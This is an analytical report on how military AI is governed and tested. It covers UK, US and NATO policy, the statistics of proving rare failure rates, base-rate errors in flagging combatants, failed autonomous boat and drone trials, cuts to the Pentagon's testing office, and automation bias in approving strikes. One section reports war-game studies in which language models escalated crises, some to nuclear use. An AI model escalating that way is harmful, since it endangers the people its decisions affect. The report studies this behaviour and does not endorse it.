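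This argument has some merit. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons, which may have to open fire faster than a person can react. A rule that someone must approve every shot could leave the crew defenceless. Limits on a technology can also block harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A ban on machine learning in weapons would rule out software that predicts when a missile's battery will fail, but allow a weapon with fixed rules that fires at anything warm.

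The comparison with electricity is less convincing as evidence that the processes will work. Electrical engineers have more than a century of accidents and standards to learn from. The ministry concedes in the statement that some AI is unpredictable and hard to interpret, which makes it harder to test and certify. Its Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety across the armed forces, had yet to examine how to assure AI in future, so the ministry was relying partly on processes that did not yet exist. Problems found late are also harder to act on, because by then the ministry has spent the money and commanders are expecting the system.

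The ministry does set one early limit, rejecting weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But setting the weapon's operating parameters in advance can count as involvement, so the limit excludes fewer weapons than it might seem to. A panel of experts from inside and outside the ministry advised on the ethical principles but had no part in the policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety.

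### What JSP 936 requires

Two years later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) set out many of the missing processes. This joint service publication (JSP) is internal policy that all ministry staff must apply from an AI system's first concept to its disposal. It covers image recognition in surveillance, planning tools, and language models for personnel work. It excludes search engines, as well as office assistants when their output carries little risk.

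Each of the ministry's top-level budget organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate ethical assurance, meaning evidence and argument that its use is acceptable. When a system passes from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The organisation's board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, the senior civil servant responsible for AI policy.

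Project teams must assess the ethical risks at the outset and again whenever a material change alters them. The risk that remains after safeguards determines who must approve the project, and the most serious cases can go to ministers. For machine learning, teams must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record where the data came from. After updating a model, they must test its old behaviour as well as the new, because a model can lose some abilities when it learns others.

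The policy also requires staff to halt development or use of an AI system that is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk, until they can manage the risk sufficiently. A team must not use AI for a particular application if it cannot get enough assurance. These rules address part of the objection to late checks, since the process can end in a refusal.

Other parts are more flexible. A project that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the added risk. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and an independent check, a weaker word than the "must" that applies to the senior officer. That officer works for the organisation that wants the system, as do the officials who accept risk under the American safety standard.

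### NATO and the three sets compared

NATO's members agreed on six principles of responsible use in October 2021. These resemble the five American principles but add lawfulness as a separate principle. Each member applies them through its own ministry. The UK Ministry of Defence considers its principles closely aligned with NATO's, and in 2024 it was supporting a NATO review board that was developing a certification standard. Allies could check for a certificate before using each other's software. The British senior officers must already satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets UK policy before their organisations use it.

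| Instrument | Principles | Binding force | Named responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | Department policy, in general terms | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate human judgement over force; consistency with the 2020 principles | Internal rule for Department staff, with exemptions and a waiver | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for each weapon that needs review |
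| UK *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability | Ministry policy statement | Second Permanent Secretary |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | The same five | Internal rule for ministry staff, which projects can adapt; reaches suppliers through contracts | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each top-level organisation |
| NATO principles (2021) | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation | Political commitment by member governments | None; each member makes its own arrangements |

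A framework from outside the ministries helps show what these lists leave out. *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (2021), by Mariarosaria Taddeo and three colleagues, proposes five principles: justified and overridable uses, just and transparent systems and processes, human moral responsibility, meaningful human control, and reliable AI systems. All three official lists cover reliability, responsibility and bias in some form. The American and NATO lists also provide for switching a system off, which makes its use partly overridable.

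The word "justified" has no clear American counterpart. The Department's "reliable" principle requires a well-defined use, but a use can be well defined and still be a bad idea. NATO's lawfulness principle deals only with what the law forbids. The British human-centricity principle comes closest, because the ministry accepts that using a system may be unethical if its harm to people outweighs its benefits.

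They may match partly because Taddeo contributed to both. She sat on the panel that helped the ministry develop its principles, and the statement lists her as an ethics fellow of the ministry's research laboratory. Her framework is therefore a more independent test of the American and NATO lists than of the British one.

### From "reliable" to a measurable requirement

The British reliability principle is one sentence: "AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure." Suppose a British headquarters buys the hypothetical tool that ranks buildings by how likely they are to hide a rocket launcher. The team has to turn that sentence into something it can test, and JSP 936 explains much of how to do so.

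The team must first define the conditions in which the tool will work, which engineers call its operational design domain. It chooses daylight, clear weather, towns of a certain size and video from two approved cameras. The policy requires tests on "realistic edge cases", so the team includes plywood decoys, which an enemy can be expected to use. It must also decide how convincing to make them, which depends on its judgement of the enemy.

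The team must also set a performance target. The policy gives no figure, but it suggests that AI replacing an existing method may need to perform at least as well overall. If analysts with maps are right about 80% of the buildings they pick, the headquarters' existing standard of 17 correct buildings in the top 20, or 85%, meets that condition. But that standard covers only the buildings on the list. The team also needs a target for the share of all launchers that the tool finds, and a commander has to choose the balance between the two.

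The team then needs to test enough buildings. In the earlier trial the tool got 18 out of 20 right, or 90%, but a tool with a true success rate of only 72% would do at least that well about one time in 20. The evidence would be much stronger if the tool got 180 right out of 200 fairly chosen buildings, because a tool below the 85% standard would have less than a 3% chance of scoring that high. The policy calls for a level of confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure", but it doesn't specify whether a 5%, 3% or 0.1% chance of passing a substandard tool is low enough when failure could mean a strike on the wrong building.

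The team's main requirement might be that at least 180 of 200 buildings that the tool ranks in its top-20 lists contain a launcher. The test would take place in the stated conditions, with decoys present, on images that the developers have never seen. A separate group of testers can judge the result as a pass or a fail.

The team also has to show that the tool behaves safely outside those conditions. For example, it could give no ranking in fog. Because launchers move, the team might make each score expire after 30 minutes. Once the tool is in service, staff must monitor its performance and its surroundings, and take it out of use if its behaviour goes beyond acceptable bounds.

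Even then, 85% is good enough only because a responsible official accepts it. The result also doesn't account for the 60 people sheltering in the cellar. Human-centricity covers them by requiring the team to identify everyone the tool could affect and judge whether its benefits outweigh the harm. But the policy gives no unit for comparing the two, so the part of the decision that matters most to those people is left to judgement.

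The newest American definition of reliability, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Taken literally, this excludes any tool that is wrong about some buildings, unless the requirement itself allows for errors. The memorandum also defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance outside its intended conditions, whereas the British policy calls for an appropriate response in those conditions. A tool that stops producing results in fog may therefore meet the British definition but not the American one.

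### Which American texts still apply in October 2026?

President Trump signed that memorandum in June 2026. It gave the Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed in September, but it is not confirmed that the Department has issued a new version. The 2023 text was still current on 24 July, when Just Security described the update as pending. Anyone relying on its definitions or its senior review should check for a replacement.

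The memorandum withdrew National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. It does not mention the five principles of 2020. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and bars agencies from using AI to embed ideological bias. Reliability and controllability overlap with the 2020 principles, but the ban on embedding ideological bias is much narrower than the earlier commitment to reduce unintended bias of any kind.

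The Department must bring its other policies into line with the memorandum. It is unconfirmed whether the Department has kept, rewritten or dropped the 2020 principles, the implementation plan and the toolkit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already pressed for faster adoption of AI in his strategy memorandum of January 2026. In any case, the policy assessed in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, with no role for external regulators.

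At least one new rule still requires traceability. Since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test the Department's software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An auditor can check for such a record far more easily than for "appropriate understanding". But the rule covers how teams produce software, and the record would not explain why a targeting tool chose a particular building.

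The Department's spoken assurances can go further than its written rules. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish the text. Bloomberg's reporters read it, and their account, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says a chapter on the future foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. Asked about this, an official said the Department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The 2023 directive does not guarantee this, so the Department could abandon the practice without breaking the directive.

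Congress may make part of the promise harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement standard and the review process into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would add to the standard by requiring that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

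Another provision in the Senate's version of the bill would require the Department's operational testing office to make sure that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The bill was not yet final when the article discussed it in early October. The Department's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

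## What can testing show about a military AI system?

In test and evaluation, a military runs trials to check that a system works as required. Testers usually start with cheap tests of single parts and finish with expensive exercises involving soldiers. They can establish quite firmly how a system performed in the conditions they tried. Commanders want to know how it will perform in a war, and to predict that, testers need enough trials in conditions similar enough to combat.

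### From the laboratory to the field

Engineers would start by testing the components of the hypothetical drone whose vision software might follow the wrong truck. They would show the software stored pictures of trucks and count how often it picks the right one. A computer can process thousands of pictures in an hour, so this is a good stage for finding specific weaknesses, such as trouble with snow-covered trucks. But the test leaves out the camera, the radio and the operator, and a part that passes alone can still fail when connected to the others.

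In a simulation, the software flies a computer model of the drone over modelled terrain. The engineers can try situations that would be too rare or dangerous to stage, such as friendly soldiers driving a captured enemy truck. The results are only as good as the model, so the engineers have to validate it against physical tests. The Department of Defense's operational testing office (DOT&E) checks weapons independently of the programmes that build them. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that rival countries are developing weapons faster than the Department can build validated models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

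Developmental trials use real hardware on a test range. The programme's engineers fly the drone with dummy bombs, check it against its specification and fix what breaks. They find problems with glare, vibration and batteries that the simulation left out. However, they know the range, and they know the system far better than a soldier will. They also lack settled methods for testing AI. The Department published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* for this stage in February 2025. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department's developmental testing office, still describes the methods and tools as emerging, and comprehensive testing as difficult for many AI components.

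In operational trials, ordinary users test the system in conditions close to those of war. For example, a unit might fly a drone in an exercise against people who play the enemy, with the training and lack of sleep it would have in a war. Testers may learn that operators misread a warning or switch off a feature that annoys them. DOT&E points out that surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. These trials are expensive, so there are few of them, and safety rules limit their realism by ruling out tests such as dropping live bombs near an army's own soldiers.

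Monitoring after fielding is the only stage of testing that involves a real enemy. It can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, and a gradual decline in performance as the enemy changes its vehicles. But some errors are easier to see than others. If the drone misses an enemy truck, the army may find the truck later. If it destroys a farmer's truck in territory the army does not hold, the army may record an enemy kill. The records will then make the drone look better than it is, and a new version trained on them will repeat the mistake.

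### How many clean trials are enough?

Failures that kill the wrong people should be rare, and rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

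(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 2 days |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 15 days |
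| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | Just over 4 years |

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a system's error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Even that error rate may be too high for a busy headquarters. At the pace of the US strikes on Iran, about 340 a day, it would mean a wrong strike about once a month.

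At 95% confidence, an army that tests 20 systems with failure rates right at the limit should expect one of them to pass every trial. The figure does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Independent trials are also harder to get than they seem. Suppose the engineers fly the drone 300 times and take 100 video frames from each flight. The frames from one flight show the same truck in the same light, so the software will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. As evidence, the 30,000 frames are closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000.

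A simulation can produce 30,000 runs overnight, but the formula bounds only the failure rate in the simulation. The engineers still need flights to show that the real drone fails in the same situations.

### Why a war is not a larger trial

The 3/n limit applies to future use only if the trials are a fair sample of it. The maker of an aircraft engine can come close to that, because the weather does not adapt to the engine. This is harder for a weapon, because enemies change what they do to defeat it, and armies also end up fighting in places where they did not test.

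AI researchers call a system "brittle" if its performance drops rapidly outside the conditions it learned from, including after changes that a person would think irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon that learns from pictures of many landscapes but is tested only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it until it does well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though it learned from tropical pictures too. This scenario is hypothetical, not an experiment, but the mechanism is familiar to machine learning developers, who call it overfitting.

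Deception, such as the plywood launchers, can make test results more misleading than terrain can, because the enemy chooses when to use it. Suppose the drone's software picks the wrong truck in 0.1% of ordinary cases and in 20% of cases with a decoy. If decoys appear in 1% of trials, the testers will measure an error rate of about 0.3%. If the enemy then learns how the drone works and puts decoys in half the places it flies, the error rate will rise to about 10%. More trials with the original share of decoys would only have made the testers more confident in the 0.3% figure.

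Anduril, the maker of the Altius drone, had a similar experience. Early in the war, it sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, where they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the start, and that the Ghost X it delivered in December 2023 had fixed them. Armies do learn this way in a war, but the first units to use the drone bear the consequences of its failures.

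Testers can ask inventive people to play the enemy and reward them for beating the system. That is probably the best way to find out how it can fail. These tests do not produce a failure rate, though, because nobody knows how often a real enemy would try each trick.

### Looking for 100 combatants among 10,000 people

A tool can perform as well in use as it did in trials and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an army uses software to search for combatants in a district of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants. If the software flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians, it will flag 90 combatants and 495 civilians.

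| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilians | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people the system flags are combatants, or about 15%. This is because civilians outnumber combatants 99 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among combatants.

A supplier could truthfully describe this software as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. The trials could also mislead the army. If the testers used equal numbers of combatants and civilians, as developers often do, about 95% of the flags would be right. An officer who read that result might reasonably trust the list, even though most of the people on it would be civilians.

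For 90% of the flags to be right in this district, the software could wrongly flag no more than 10 civilians, or about 0.1% of them, which is a fiftyfold improvement. Adding a second source of information might be an easier way to reduce false flags. If a separate sensor with the same error rates checked all 585 flagged people, 81 combatants and about 25 civilians would remain on the list, and 77% of the flags would be right. This assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on phone records, both will wrongly flag a civilian who borrowed a fighter's phone.

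A buyer therefore needs the two error rates separately, and an estimate of how common combatants are where the army will use the tool. That estimate is often a guess. If the district had only 20 combatants, the software would flag 18 of them and 499 civilians.

### Autonomous boats and aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Most of what the public knows about trials of autonomous vehicles comes from announcements of success and from leaks about failure, and the leaks contain more detail.

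In July 2025, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters obtained videos of the collision. In a separate test on 23 June, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain, who survived, into the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, someone had inadvertently sent a command.

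A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Testing each component separately would probably not have found such breakdowns. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Department's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product.

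In May of that year, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Stopping may be the safest response on a test range, but it makes a boat an easy target in battle. In November, one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground during an Air Force test in Florida, and a second spiralled down in another test.

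Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many of those flights had failed. The crashes alone are not enough to judge the Altius, because two in ten flights would be alarming but two in a thousand might be acceptable for a cheap drone. Anduril is also right that developmental tests are meant to expose failures, and a programme that reports none at this stage may not be testing hard enough.

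The trials reported in 2026 went better. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes a T38 Devil Ray boat that operated for 192 hours without a crew or escort, travelling about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific. That endurance is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if nothing went wrong, 192 hours would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about one failure every 64 hours. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) describes a demonstration of about three and a half hours near Long Beach, in which a 368-ton ship navigated by itself and responded to system failures while people monitored it from shore.

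In a July exercise, the Navy drove a BlackSea boat with a live explosive warhead into the USS Peleliu, a decommissioned assault ship, and the device worked as designed (The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026)). The trial showed that the boat and warhead can work together against a ship with no crew to shoot back. In October the Navy reported that a drone had flown missions and landed on moving ships without satellite navigation or a pilot's supervision (Singsit's *NAWCAD tests GPS-free drone landings on moving US Navy ships* (2026)). Testing without satellite navigation is sensible given what jamming did to the Ghost.

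Two boats that HII built for the Marine Corps also passed sea trials that included government-led assessments and tests in degraded conditions, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026), which drew on the company's announcement. All these results are good evidence that autonomous vehicles can navigate and stay at sea, but weak evidence about whether software can distinguish a warship from a fishing boat when the warship's crew is trying to look like fishermen.

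### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models as decision-makers by having them play governments in invented crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each run, eight copies of the same model each controlled a country for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

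In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games.

The 95% figure is not an estimate of what would happen if an army used these models, because the games differ from a real command post. In the games, the model plays the head of government, decides alone, and picks from options that the researcher wrote. It may also treat the crisis as fiction and produce the kind of ending common in stories about nuclear crises. A model in a real headquarters would more likely summarise reports or draft options for officers who have superiors, lawyers and other sources of information.

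People also behave differently in games, so comparing models with human players answers part of the objection. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models simulated the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers.

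That sensitivity to wording probably matters more to a headquarters than the nuclear endings do, because two officers who describe the same situation in different words may get different plans. An army can test for this without making up a war scenario. It can give its own planning tool 20 descriptions of one situation, all with the same facts, and count how often the recommendation changes.

### The Department's operational testing office

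Congress created the role of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone outside the buying process would report on whether weapons work in combat. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and to end its contractor support within seven days. The official reasons, given in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

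Sources differ on how many staff the Pentagon's testing office had before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, 82 of them civilians, while Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026 (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026), so after a partial recovery the office had about half its earlier civilian posts.

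The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of that drop had ordinary causes, such as completed tests, mergers and cancelled programmes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast acquisition route, according to Defense News. The reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

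GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. It identified a risk, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault the office would once have caught. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports a similar view from former senior officials, who said the cut could speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight. The cut has had at least one recorded effect, as DOT&E was too short of staff to observe an August 2025 cyber assessment of the Department's own office software.

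DOT&E's annual report, published in March 2026, treats AI mainly as something the Department is not yet equipped to test. The office wants more staff skilled in software integration and data analysis so that it can collect enough data to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". It plans to study the gaps in expertise after the recent cuts to the testing workforce. It also asks for simulated ranges where autonomous systems can run in realistic conditions, and for better places to test several unmanned systems together. None of the report's programme chapters is named for an AI system, including Maven.

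In January 2025, before the staff cuts, the office reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). The cuts did not create this shortage, but they seem unlikely to ease it.

For weapons in general, the report also shows that testing was adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations that DOT&E judged, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is about normal for the past decade. This does not show that the cuts were harmless, because they came almost eight months into the fiscal year. One cause of inadequate testing was that the tested system differed from the one that troops received, and such differences are likely to become routine for AI.

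### What an update does to old results

Test results describe the version that was tested. Suppose a drone's vision model completes 30,000 trials without a failure, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate. If the company then retrains the model, engineers cannot identify any part that stayed the same. The earlier trials are still a reason to be hopeful about the new version, but they no longer support that limit.

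An updated system can make serious new mistakes even when its total score improves. Suppose the tool that ranks buildings got 180 of 200 right, and a new version gets 181. The new version may have fixed 13 old mistakes and made 12 new ones, and all 12 may involve schools. Testers should compare the two versions building by building, which takes almost no extra work if they have kept the images. They should also add fresh images from time to time, because developers who see the same test after every update will start to build for the test, even without meaning to.

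Older kinds of equipment have the same problem at a slower pace. Boeing flew prototypes of the T-7A training aircraft for hundreds of hours, but the design then changed so much that the Department's top test official said the data could not be used to assess whether the aircraft was effective or suitable (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *test and evaluation*). A chemical weapons detector finished its operational test in August 2024, and the programme then rewrote its algorithms to detect more and raise fewer false alarms. DOT&E could not accurately evaluate the detector until the programme had tested the changes.

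AI companies release new models every few months or faster, and the Department of Defense wants to field them within 30 days. A team running 20 trials a day could complete 600 in that time. If none failed, the team could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 200. That rate may be fine for a model that drafts leave forms, but for a model that helps choose 340 targets a day, it would mean more than one wrong choice every day.

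Testers can save time by automatically rerunning every stored picture and simulation for each version, and keeping flights and exercises for changes that affect what the system attacks. GAO has recommended something similar for weapons generally, with testers involved from the start and repeated tests on "digital twins", computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. The Department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one.

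An army can also decline the update. If the old version has passed its trials, works well enough and still has the supplier's support, the army can keep using it while the new one goes through the same trials. But an enemy who has learned to fool the old version can exploit that weakness during the trials, so commanders will sometimes have good reason to switch early. They should then treat the new version as a lightly tested weapon and limit what it may attack.

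## Does human approval make AI-assisted targeting safe?

Defence officials often answer worries about AI in targeting by pointing out that a person approves each strike. That person can prevent a mistake only by noticing it and stopping the attack. Laboratory experiments and recent wars provide some evidence of how often people do this, though the armed forces involved have released very little of what they know.

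### How a target reaches the approver

Analysts and software pick candidate targets from data about the battlefield and from military databases that record what each known site is. In the war with Iran, the Maven Smart System combined data from its many sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Software can then turn a candidate target into a recommendation. Maven proposed a weapon, identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and planned the direction of attack. Staff check the candidate and estimate the harm to civilians, and an authorised person approves or rejects the strike. After an attack, analysts assess what it hit.

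The earlier steps limit what the approver can notice. With the hypothetical tool that ranks buildings, for example, the duty officer sees 20 buildings, each with a score and a picture. The screen doesn't show that one picture is five years old, or that another database lists the building in it as a clinic.

The officer needs time, information and authority to disagree with the tool. If the staff propose 50 strikes a day, spending ten minutes on each takes more than eight hours. The information should be something the tool did not use, such as footage from a new drone flight over the building, because a second look at the same old picture will probably lead to the same mistake. An officer who must prove the tool wrong before rejecting a target will reject fewer than one who can simply decline. Training should also cover what the tool cannot do, such as count the people in the cellar.

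Suppose five of 50 AI-proposed targets are wrong. One officer might approve only one of the wrong targets and another might approve four, yet in both cases a human approved every strike. An army could measure this difference by slipping known false targets into exercises and counting how many its officers reject.

### What the experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow bad advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

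*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then classified ten aircraft with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

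People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI more, which could be a problem for an army that gives its officers a one-day course. But the researchers measured the background people already had, so the results don't show what a course would do. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since half of the advice was right.

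In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the paper's statistical model predicts that a member of the public would follow wrong AI advice 18.2% of the time and a cadet 8.3%. The paper also gives lower figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, as shares of all the AI-assisted rounds, including those with correct advice.

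The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). An army would want its officers to respond this way, provided the claims about testing are true.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust the more common problem, but this figure is doubtful. According to the paper, the count covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 AI-assisted rounds, and the paper counts 516, almost all of them. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch. Including those rounds would also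 make people look better at resisting wrong advice than they were, because some had already chosen the wrong answer.

Even without this problem, the results would not apply directly to a headquarters. The cadets were better at the task than the public, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, although the analysis adjusts for this. No participant was at the end of a long shift or had a superior who wanted more targets. The advice was also wrong half the time, and a military would soon stop using a targeting tool that inaccurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and her co-authors, found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. People could therefore be more likely to miss the rare mistakes of a good tool.

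### The Patriot shootdowns

In an early operational case, Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The accidents killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado and the American pilot of an F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a missile.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of machine and human errors, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The operators were therefore doing roughly what the army had prepared them to do. They might have saved the F/A-18 by concentrating better, but the army had done little to encourage its crews to question the automated system.

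Operators can also make the opposite error and reject a system's output when it is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. A rule requiring officers to distrust the system would not have helped the passengers.

### Lavender and Gospel

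The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender scored people by their resemblance to known members of armed groups, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another system, Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

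Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would not protect a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. At that pace, one officer working without a break could get through all 37,000 names on the list in under nine days. These officers also said that the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked by mistake.

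The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said its systems are tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions.

Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also think it likely that early reports of reviewers deciding in seconds were wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They mention this only in a footnote, and it does not settle the matter. The military's logs could show how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected, but the logs are not public.

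If commanders did accept a 10% error rate, longer reviews might not have changed much, because a conscientious analyst applying that standard would still have approved many of the same people as targets. The objection would then be to the standard, which raises ethical and legal questions as well as technical ones.

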